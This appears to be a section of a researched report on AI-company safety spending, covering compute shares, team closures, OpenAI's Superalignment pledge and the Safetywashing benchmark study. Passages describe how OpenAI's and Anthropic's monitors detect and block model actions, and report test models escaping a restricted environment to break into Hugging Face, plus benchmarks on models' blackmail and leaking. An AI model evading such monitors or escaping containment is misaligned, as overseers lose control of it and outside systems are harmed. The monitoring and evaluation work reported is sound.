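This estimate is rough. The week in July came after the half-year ended, and safety's share may have been different before then. The spending category also covers more than research. An employee who asks Claude to summarise a contract adds to internal use but does no R&D, so applying 6% to the whole category may give too large a sum. But the $5.93 billion is a minimum. If free access had cost nothing, the category would be $6.57 billion and the result $394 million.

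A share of compute can also differ from a share of cost. Anthropic uses four families of chips under many contracts, and compute it buys at short notice usually costs more per unit. If safety experiments tend to run on cheaper chips, 6% of the compute accounts for less than 6% of the spending.

Reasonable changes to these assumptions change the estimate considerably. If a fifth of the $5.93 billion was unrelated to research and safety's share averaged 5%, the estimate would be about $240 million. With the full $6.57 billion and a share of 8%, it would be about $530 million.

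Even $240 million would be more than the $140 million that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave in all of 2025. At the central estimate, a full year of spending would exceed $700 million, compared with about $486 million from the six large funders in 2025. Anthropic's figure excludes salaries and other companies' spending, so companies provide a large part of the money for safety research, and possibly most of it.

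Company money doesn't replace grants, however, because Anthropic decides which questions its researchers study and what they publish, and researchers elsewhere can't apply for a share of its chips. Arb Research found that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff even in its highest case. If 5% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees worked on safety, those 265 people would each have compute worth about $1.4 million over six months. A MATS fellow gets $12,000 worth, less than a hundredth as much. Fellowships last only a few months and the 265 is a guess, but even with twice as many safety staff, each would have more than 50 times as much compute as a fellow. An outside researcher who wants to run a large experiment probably needs either a very unusual grant or a job at a company.

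Measured against larger totals, the $360 million is 4% of all Anthropic's compute spending and 2.2% of its revenue for the half-year.

### Growth in the total

Anthropic's compute spending has grown so fast that safety's share could have fallen sharply even if the safety budget had not. Spending on training, research and internal use was about five times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. If safety's share was also 6% in the first half of 2025, it came to about $72 million. The same amount a year later would have been a 1.2% share. On that assumption, keeping the share at 6% required spending about $290 million more on safety research.

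It is unclear whether the 6% is an improvement, because there is no earlier measurement to compare with July's. Safety research may have started from a very low base and grown faster than capability research, or started from a higher base and grown more slowly.

The absolute sums will probably rise further. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals by stated amount would together cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. If two thirds of that went to training, research and internal use, and safety research got 6% of those two thirds, it would have roughly $4 billion a year and everything else in the category about $64 billion. The two-thirds share is unlikely to stay the same, since Anthropic wants the capacity partly to serve more customers. Anthropic can also cancel some of the contracts. Four billion dollars might pay for every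 important safety experiment, but safety research would be no closer to catching up with capability research.

### A shortage of chips

Anthropic is limited more by compute than by money. At the end of June 2026, it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to thezvi. It says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it could supply, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Giving its safety team another $100 million could therefore do little to increase the team's compute next month, because the company would have to take chips from other uses.

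The revenue a company would give up by using chips for safety research can be much more than the chips cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue from $2.38 billion of serving costs, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent. At that rate, the compute used for safety research could have brought in about $2.5 billion. The actual loss is probably smaller, because customers who are still waiting may be willing to pay less than those who already have access, and more sales would bring higher marketing costs and partner fees.

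Capability research also takes chips away from customers, but Anthropic can hope to earn the money back by selling a better model. It can also recover some of the cost of safety research, for example when customers choose a model because it is more reliable. But it can't recover the cost of safety research whose benefits go to everyone, so when chips are scarce it has a commercial reason to do too little safety research, even if its managers care about safety.

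The prospectus gives some idea of the pressure on those managers. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic plans to have AI systems improve their successors, says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this, and doesn't intend to slow down on its own. thezvi thinks Anthropic downplays both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write prospectuses for investors, and lawyers check every line, so the tone is weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave. The description of the competition is more informative, because Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate the pressure to investors.

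### OpenAI's monitoring and its 20%

OpenAI began to expand its monitoring after models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their restricted environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token (small piece of text) it produces. When they detect a possible problem, they pass the case to automated investigators, which check the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for evidence of, for example, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If an apparent violation is serious and staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

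OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors, though the amount varies with the task. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting it. It also happens during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for good results.

Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI did not claim to spend 20% of its chips, budget or researchers on alignment, although the article's headline refers to AI companies devoting 20% of their resources to the problem. The 20% figure is also unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give alignment research 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

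If a company uses 100 units of compute and 30 of them are monitored inference, a 20% monitoring overhead adds 6 units, or about 5.7% of the new total of 106. If all 100 units were monitored inference, monitoring would add 20 units and make up a sixth of the total, the highest share a 20% overhead can produce. OpenAI's real share depends on how much inference it monitors. In August the system covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, as well as all tool use by Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. By November OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), so the total compute used for monitoring may well have risen.

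Monitoring is better understood as part of the cost of training and using dangerous models safely than as research, so even an exact share would not measure safety research. Research produces knowledge that people can apply to later models, and often to other companies' models, whereas monitoring applies existing methods to one company's systems and has to be repeated every time a model runs. If OpenAI doubled its reinforcement learning, it would need roughly twice as much monitoring, and its "safety compute" would roughly double without any additional experiments.

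Anthropic's monitoring shows how the two kinds of activity differ in scale. An automated monitor checks every action by agents on the company's internal platform before it is carried out. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000. A second system checks records afterwards and selects roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases go to people. This work could prevent serious damage, but each additional blocked action teaches researchers little about why models misbehave. Ghaffary's phrase "safety monitoring" is therefore a misleading description of Anthropic's 6%, which by Infobae's account covers work such as alignment and interpretability.

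The two activities do support each other. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity depend on the kind of knowledge that interpretability research produces, so monitoring gives companies a practical reason to fund that research. OpenAI also studies what it calls monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, cheating is easier to catch when the model writes out its plan to cheat. Developing better ways to measure monitorability is research, but running a finished monitor on the day's training is not. The same distinction applies to security, where OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its isolated environments. This mainly tests whether the environments are secure, though an unexpected escape could also reveal something new about the models.

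### The cost of a pause

OpenAI also spent less on training for a time. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources towards safety. It gave priority to safety and alignment projects when it moved work into more secure environments, and ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to see how its models behaved.

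Such a shift is hard to compare with Anthropic's 6%. The 6% is a share of one week's research compute, while OpenAI's shift was a change from an earlier level. If a company moved a tenth of its compute to safety for only two weeks, it would add less than 0.4% of a year's compute. The work also included engineering, such as isolating untrusted code and tightening network restrictions, and tests of particular models.

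The pause was costly, and OpenAI said its higher security standards had caused significant expense and delay. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the extra monitoring, and that Anthropic said in August it saw no need to slow down. None of these costs would appear in a safety research budget.

Anthropic's accounts show that it spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in 26 weeks, or about $230 million a week. Leaving all that compute idle during a two-week pause would have wasted roughly $460 million, more than its safety research is estimated to have used in six months. OpenAI's pause was much narrower, and it could use the free chips for other work, so it presumably lost a far smaller fraction of its spending. But a company that expects more interruptions has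 a commercial reason to pay for research that makes them rarer. That reason is strongest for research on robustness, control and the detection of misbehaviour, because failures there can stop a training run. It is much weaker for fairness, because a model that treats some job applicants worse than others can go through training without setting off any alarm.

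## Company teams that were created, cut or closed

Anthropic's 6% figure covers a single week in 2026. Company teams' histories span several years, so they are better evidence of whether a company keeps supporting safety-relevant research when it becomes expensive or inconvenient.

### Ethics teams at Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Google's Ethical AI team studied bias and other social effects of machine learning. In December 2020 its co-leader Timnit Gebru lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google dismissed the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of breaking its rules on confidential documents. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, several of the department's leaders left in the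 uproar after Gebru's departure.

In May 2021 Marian Croak, the executive who had taken charge of responsible AI at Google, announced plans to double her staff to 200 researchers. If Google carried out the plan, it spent more on such research after the dispute than before. But its researchers also had reason to be more careful about criticising Google's products, which headcount does not measure.

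Twitter set up a team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability in 2021 to check its own algorithms for bias and other unintended harms. According to Gizmodo (2022), Twitter recruited well-known critics of the technology industry and acted on some of their findings. For example, it stopped using an automatic photo-cropping program after the team found evidence of racial bias. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off all but one member of the team. Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen of the people affected, but did not give the team's full size.

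Twitter told its staff it needed a smaller workforce to put the company "on a healthy path", and it was reportedly cutting about half of its 7,500 employees. The closure therefore shows that Musk thought the ethics team mattered less than the half he kept, but not that he singled out ethics. Other technical researchers lost their jobs in the same month, when Facebook's owner, Meta, laid off 11,000 people, including a 50-person research team that worked on machine-learning infrastructure, VentureBeat reported.

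The reasons Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team are clearer, because Platformer obtained a recording of a staff meeting. The team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They helped product teams apply the company's principles for responsible AI, partly with a role-playing game in which designers tried to foresee harms. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team elsewhere, leaving about seven people. On the recording, John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

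*Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) also reports that Microsoft called the team's work "trailblazing". Microsoft said it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its AI principles over the previous six years, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI. It gave no figures, but the claim is easy to believe because a company of its size could replace seven people many times over without outsiders noticing.

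Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had warned that Bing Image Creator, a tool that generates pictures from written descriptions, could copy the style of living artists, and suggested blocking prompts that contained the artists' names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing this, while Microsoft said it had made changes in response to the team's concerns. Most of the team's work was closer to product design than to research, so closing the team may have had little effect on how much fairness research Microsoft did.

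Fortune (2023) described technology companies as gradually cutting their ethics teams to win the AI race. The recording supports this explanation for Microsoft. The explanation fits Twitter poorly, because Twitter made its cuts mainly to save money, several weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team, which had looked for problems such as bias in the company's models. Earlier layoffs had already shrunk the team. Most remaining members moved to the generative AI product group, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. They may do so, but they also take on the deadlines of the groups they join, which may leave less time for research that doesn't help the next release.

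### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They wanted to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run it on a very large scale.

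The team first had to make sure that this automated researcher was trustworthy. The team planned to use AI systems to help judge answers that people could not easily check. It would also search automatically for bad behaviour, which OpenAI classed as robustness work, and for problems inside the model, which OpenAI called automated interpretability. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. The plan did not include fairness, and OpenAI listed bias and discrimination among the problems that its existing safety work would continue to address.

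OpenAI promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge was therefore a fixed amount, a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, although many people thought it also covered chips acquired later.

The pledge also did not set a schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said nobody had told the team how to calculate the amount. The pledge could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

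The difference is large. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year when it made the pledge, and that amount then doubled every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth year.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in each of the four years | Share of all compute over four years | Share in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
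| Mostly in the fourth year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 1.3% | 2.1% |

In this example, superintelligence alignment gets about 5% of OpenAI's compute even on the most generous reading, slightly less than Anthropic's 6% for all safety work. If OpenAI's compute grew faster, the share would be smaller. On the last reading, OpenAI could give the work almost nothing for three years without breaking its promise, and nobody could show until July 2027 that it had failed.

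### Refused requests

In May 2024 six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% of compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects between those decisions. The team's regular budget was far below the promised amount, and OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions.

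The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. This is better evidence of a shortage than a low share of compute alone would be, because the researchers had projects in mind, asked for the chips and did not get them.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, and some may have been sympathetic to the team. But Leike said much the same under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

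According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. That would be consistent with the pledge if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, but the people Kahn interviewed knew of no such plan. Even with such a plan, the team would have needed enough compute in the first three years to develop its methods.

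Five of the sources said that the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The five thought he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, keeping the company's public promise depended in practice on one executive's standing there.

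### The dissolution and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four-year plan. OpenAI then told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the team would become part of OpenAI's broader research efforts.

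Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and defended a different approach to safety, with more effort put into testing the models OpenAI was developing and less into theoretical methods for controlling much more powerful ones. There are reasonable arguments for studying systems that already exist. They also said they were willing to delay a model's release until it met their safety standard. In their reply, they did not explain why OpenAI had refused compute to a team whose research it had called critical to its mission less than a year earlier.

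That July, in a letter published by the US Senate, five US senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to honor its pledge to dedicate 20% of its compute to safety research or, if it was not going to, what percentage it was providing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI promised to keep its commitment over multiple years. Because the senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI was not going to dedicate 20%, this answer did not require it to give one.

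OpenAI also told the senators that it had always intended the compute for safety work across the company rather than for one team. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access* (2024) describes a commitment of "at least 20%" to company-wide safety efforts.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected "many teams" to contribute, so it did not explicitly promise the whole amount to Sutskever and Leike. However, it promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate work. If OpenAI now counts ordinary product safety towards the 20%, it can meet the new version of the pledge with much less research on the original problem.

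OpenAI does not appear to have published accounts that would settle the matter. A careful version of the common criticism is that OpenAI gave the team far less compute than people reasonably expected and later described the purpose of the compute more broadly. Whether OpenAI broke the literal promise depends on how it uses the compute by July 2027 and what it counts toward the promise.

More researchers left after the team closed. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, so he was not a neutral observer. His figure also depends on whom he counted as working on safety.

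### Later changes at OpenAI

OpenAI later closed other teams. It closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. In July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left.

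Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. Critics replied that a safety team has less power to delay a product if it reports to the head of research. Both effects could easily occur. Safety researchers who take part from the start can prevent some problems with little effort, but they may find it harder to object later when their own manager wants to release a model.

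The largest dispute concerns OpenAI's Preparedness team. According to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026), OpenAI created the team in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, including the risk that they could copy themselves or help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* attributes the word "streamlining" to OpenAI, which was preparing to go public and wanted staff to focus on ChatGPT.

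In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI denied the report that it had disbanded the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks. The disagreement is largely about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Nobody seems to have lost a job. In 2025, OpenAI had already described its preparedness work as distributed across several teams, so some of the change probably happened well before the report.

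The Next Web gives arguments for and against placing specialists beside engineers instead of in a central team. They can influence what the engineers build, whereas companies can ignore a central team's warnings. But when each specialist sees only one kind of risk, it is harder for anyone to judge a model as a whole and for outsiders to know who is responsible. The reported closure is a poor guide to OpenAI's spending, since the company paused some training and moved resources towards safety only weeks later.

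OpenAI has also started to bring in outsiders. In April 2026 it launched a fellowship for external safety researchers, and in November it announced agreements with four independent evaluators. According to ITPro, the evaluators can get access to source code, training data, unfinished models and the staff involved. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, another evaluator, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI can't disband these organisations, but it could presumably stop giving them access once the agreements end. It made the arrangements partly to meet commitments under a voluntary agreement with the White House.

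### Growth gets less attention

Anthropic, founded in 2021, built up its thirteen safety-related teams, including interpretability, within about four years. Google DeepMind's main team for the safety of advanced AI said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Together, these increases made the team about 90% larger in the period when OpenAI created and closed its Superalignment team.

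Such growth rarely makes headlines, but Microsoft's layoff of about seven people did. Suppose ten companies each have 30 safety researchers. Two close their teams and dismiss everyone, and the other eight each hire 15 more researchers. Newspapers report the two closures, but the total number of researchers has risen from 300 to 360. A list of closures therefore isn't enough to tell whether the industry as a whole is spending less.

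Team closures don't show whether safety research has shrunk, even at a single company. OpenAI had closed three of its teams by early 2026, but it reportedly still had about 200 safety staff. Kokotajlo's figure of 30 is a narrower count, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

People who leave can also continue their research elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to work on similar problems, so OpenAI lost more than the field did, and the Superalignment team's closure was not a complete loss. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a report in The Economist that puts the company's total funding at $8 billion, more than 16 times what the six large AI safety funders gave in 2025. But the company aims to build superintelligence as well as make it safe, and the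 total doesn't show how much pays for safety research, so counting all of it as safety funding would be misleading.

What people work on after a reorganisation matters more than whether their old team still exists. A researcher who made chatbots harder to trick can do nearly the same work in a product group, because customers want reliable chatbots. Someone who studied how to control systems that don't exist yet, or whether the company's own products discriminate, will probably find it harder to continue that work there. None of the closed teams described here worked mainly on interpretability or robustness, which fits this explanation. But there are only a few cases, and a company could have closed a small interpretability group without reporters finding out.

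## Whether safety work can be separated from capability work

Much safety-relevant research also makes models more capable as a side effect, which is called a capability spillover. Any estimate of safety research's share of papers, staff, money or compute therefore depends on how such work is classified.

### Three examples

Companies commonly train chatbots on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people reject answers that insult them or explain how to make a poison, the chatbot gives fewer such answers. But people also prefer correct and complete answers, so the same training makes the chatbot more useful. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that a model better aligned with human preferences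 may be far more capable, because people like intelligent assistants.

Interpretability can help engineers improve a model as well as make it safe. An engineer who can see which internal computations produced a wrong answer can try to correct them, whether the answer was dangerous or merely useless. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes debugging as a main aim of Goodfire's work at OpenAI. If Goodfire's researchers find the fault in a failing run early, OpenAI gets a good model sooner and wastes less compute.

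Robustness is close to what customers call reliability. A self-driving car that copes with fog and odd road markings is safer than one that doesn't, and its maker can sell it in more places. But not all robustness research makes a system more capable. Ren and colleagues mention the analogy that people with more resistance to toxins aren't noticeably more intelligent. Similarly, a chatbot that ignores a string of nonsense characters designed to break its safeguards may be no better at anything else.

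### The "Safetywashing" study

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, listed several verbal arguments of this sort for and against most of the fields they studied. They called all of these arguments "dubious" and measured the overlap between safety and capability instead. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

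They first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on twelve benchmarks (standard tests) in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its results were more spread out. A model's capability score *c* is a weighted sum of its rescaled results *z*:

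*c* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>12</sub>*z*<sub>12</sub>

Principal component analysis combines the twelve sets of results into one score for each model, using the weights *w* that make the models' scores differ as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. This score captured 71% of the variation in the results, so a model that did well in one subject tended to do well in the others.

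Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is +1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. The researchers treated any correlation below 0.40 as low.

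| What the benchmark measures (higher is safer) | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | +0.82 |
| Robustness to questions chosen to fool older models | ANLI | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | +0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | +0.79 |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | +0.62 |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | +0.33 |
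| Confidence that matches accuracy | Calibration error | +0.20 |
| Robustness to jailbreaks | Three benchmarks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ (ambiguous questions) | −0.37 |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with capability. More capable models coped better with text that had fooled earlier models, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks. The main bias benchmarks had low correlations with capability. However, a version of BBQ in which the text supplies the answer had a correlation of +0.77, and Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for using it as a measure of safety. They left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks,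 so the study provides no evidence about that field.

A small change in scoring can determine whether a benchmark tracks capability. The Brier score, often used in forecasting, is the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but still gets a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for its errors. Another model is 90% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time. It gets a penalty of (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 for overconfidence and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for its errors, or 0.17 in total. Lower is better, so the overconfident model wins because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The version in the table, which leaves out the penalty for errors, had a correlation of only 0.20.

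Ren and colleagues suggested several reasons capability work gets labeled as safety work. Readers tend to assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want grants. If they are right, some of the growth in safety papers and spending is relabeled capability work. They recommended that researchers leave problems that larger models will probably solve and work on those that will persist or get worse.

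### Objections to the method

A correlation across models is weak evidence about a particular research project. If a new technique greatly improved a model's TruthfulQA score and changed nothing else, it would plainly be separable from capability research, even though TruthfulQA scores track capability across models. Ren and colleagues accepted that researchers can avoid the problem by testing a technique on one fixed model, but thought that people tend to abandon such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. They gave the example of research on corrupted images, where early measures accounted for capability and later ones did not.

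The correlations could also have a common cause. A company rich enough to train a very capable model can afford more safety research too, so its model may do well on both kinds of benchmark. Some of the benchmarks were also never meant to measure safety by themselves. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with a correlation of +0.78, was designed for experiments on how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. A model's score when it answers alone measures its knowledge, which is unsurprisingly correlated with capability.

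Even where the correlation is high, moving researchers elsewhere could be a mistake, because a property can improve with every new model and still not be good enough by the time people rely on it. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either, as Ren and colleagues stressed, since a benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation of about zero. WMDP's score goes up when a model knows less about weapons, so its correlation with capability is negative, and stronger than that of any other benchmark in the table. Training a larger model isn't enough to improve the score, so the study counted WMDP as safe from misuse.

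### Later evidence

No one seems to have repeated the study exactly on the models of 2026, but several newer studies are relevant. In the broadest, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same subject. The general pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

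BBQ, a fairness benchmark, asks questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John both go to the gym. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, so apparent progress on fairness may partly be progress in reasoning.

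Desai and colleagues also give reason to doubt some of the 2024 correlations. Benchmarks with the same scoring format resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did, especially when another language model did the scoring. The twelve capability benchmarks in the 2024 study all have fixed right answers, as do ETHICS and TruthfulQA, while the jailbreak benchmarks score free-form replies. Format could therefore explain part of the difference between the jailbreak benchmarks and the other two safety benchmarks.

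The link between safety and capability is weaker for AI agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge were better at completing customer-service tasks (+0.60), but less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the team extended the blackmail test to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, but the data were too noisy to show whether it had changed. The team also found that two safety benchmarks that seemed to conflict strongly among seven models (−0.64) did not conflict among 18 (+0.02). The 2024 study's correlations are more reliable because it used 26 models, but small differences between them probably mean little.

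Wang and colleagues also compared developers. Among models with similar knowledge, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the differences in rank on blackmail and leaks, and more than half on jailbreaks. The analysis was exploratory and included only a few models per company, but it suggests that a company's choices can make a model safer or less safe without changing what it knows. This is what one would expect if at least some safety work can be separated from capability work.

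*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how inclined models are to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with Chatbot Arena, which the 2024 study had classed as an alignment benchmark. Relabelling a benchmark can therefore be enough to change whether safety appears separable from capability. There is also no single safety score to compare with capability. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 data and found that the benchmarks weakly correlated with capability were mostly weakly correlated with each other too, except for the three on jailbreaks.

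### A rule for counting compute

A company that reports how it divides its research has to classify its projects, and benchmark correlations don't provide a method for doing so. Larsen and Dean proposed one in November 2026. The company first logs everything its chips do. The entry for a research job records who owns it, when it ran and on which type of chip, what code and data it used, and whether an AI agent started it. The company then converts chip hours into a common unit, since an hour on a new chip provides more compute than an hour on an old one. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle.

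It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods and an estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random, with greater odds for projects that use more compute. An outside auditor checks the report. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties, such as their financial disclosures.

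One definition of capability work includes any use of compute that has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also makes models safer. This covers experiments to improve algorithms, training more capable models, and generating or filtering data. But the accompanying list of categories is looser and allows "non-capabilities" research to have minimal effects on capability. The definition's proponents admit that there are many edge cases, and think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from compute classed as non-capabilities work.

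The strict rule makes sense given their aim of slowing AI development by moving compute from capability research to customers and safety research. If a company agreed to limit its capability research, counting some of that research as safety work would weaken the limit. The opposite error would do less harm. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any agreement to slow down, short of turning off the chips, needs audited disclosures of this kind.

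In a made-up example from Larsen and Dean's proposal, capability research gets 64% of all compute and other research gets 4%. Other research therefore gets about 6% of research compute, which matches Anthropic's own figure, although Anthropic may have used a different rule. In their example of a slowdown, capability research falls to 19% of all compute and other research rises to 11%, but most of the freed compute goes to customers.

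### Five projects under three rules

Suppose a company uses 900 of its 1,000 units of research compute on work that nobody would call safety research, and the other 100 on five projects that its safety team started. The benefits in the table are invented scores on a common scale.

| Project | Compute | Safety benefit | Capability benefit | By main purpose | By larger effect | By any capability benefit |
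|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
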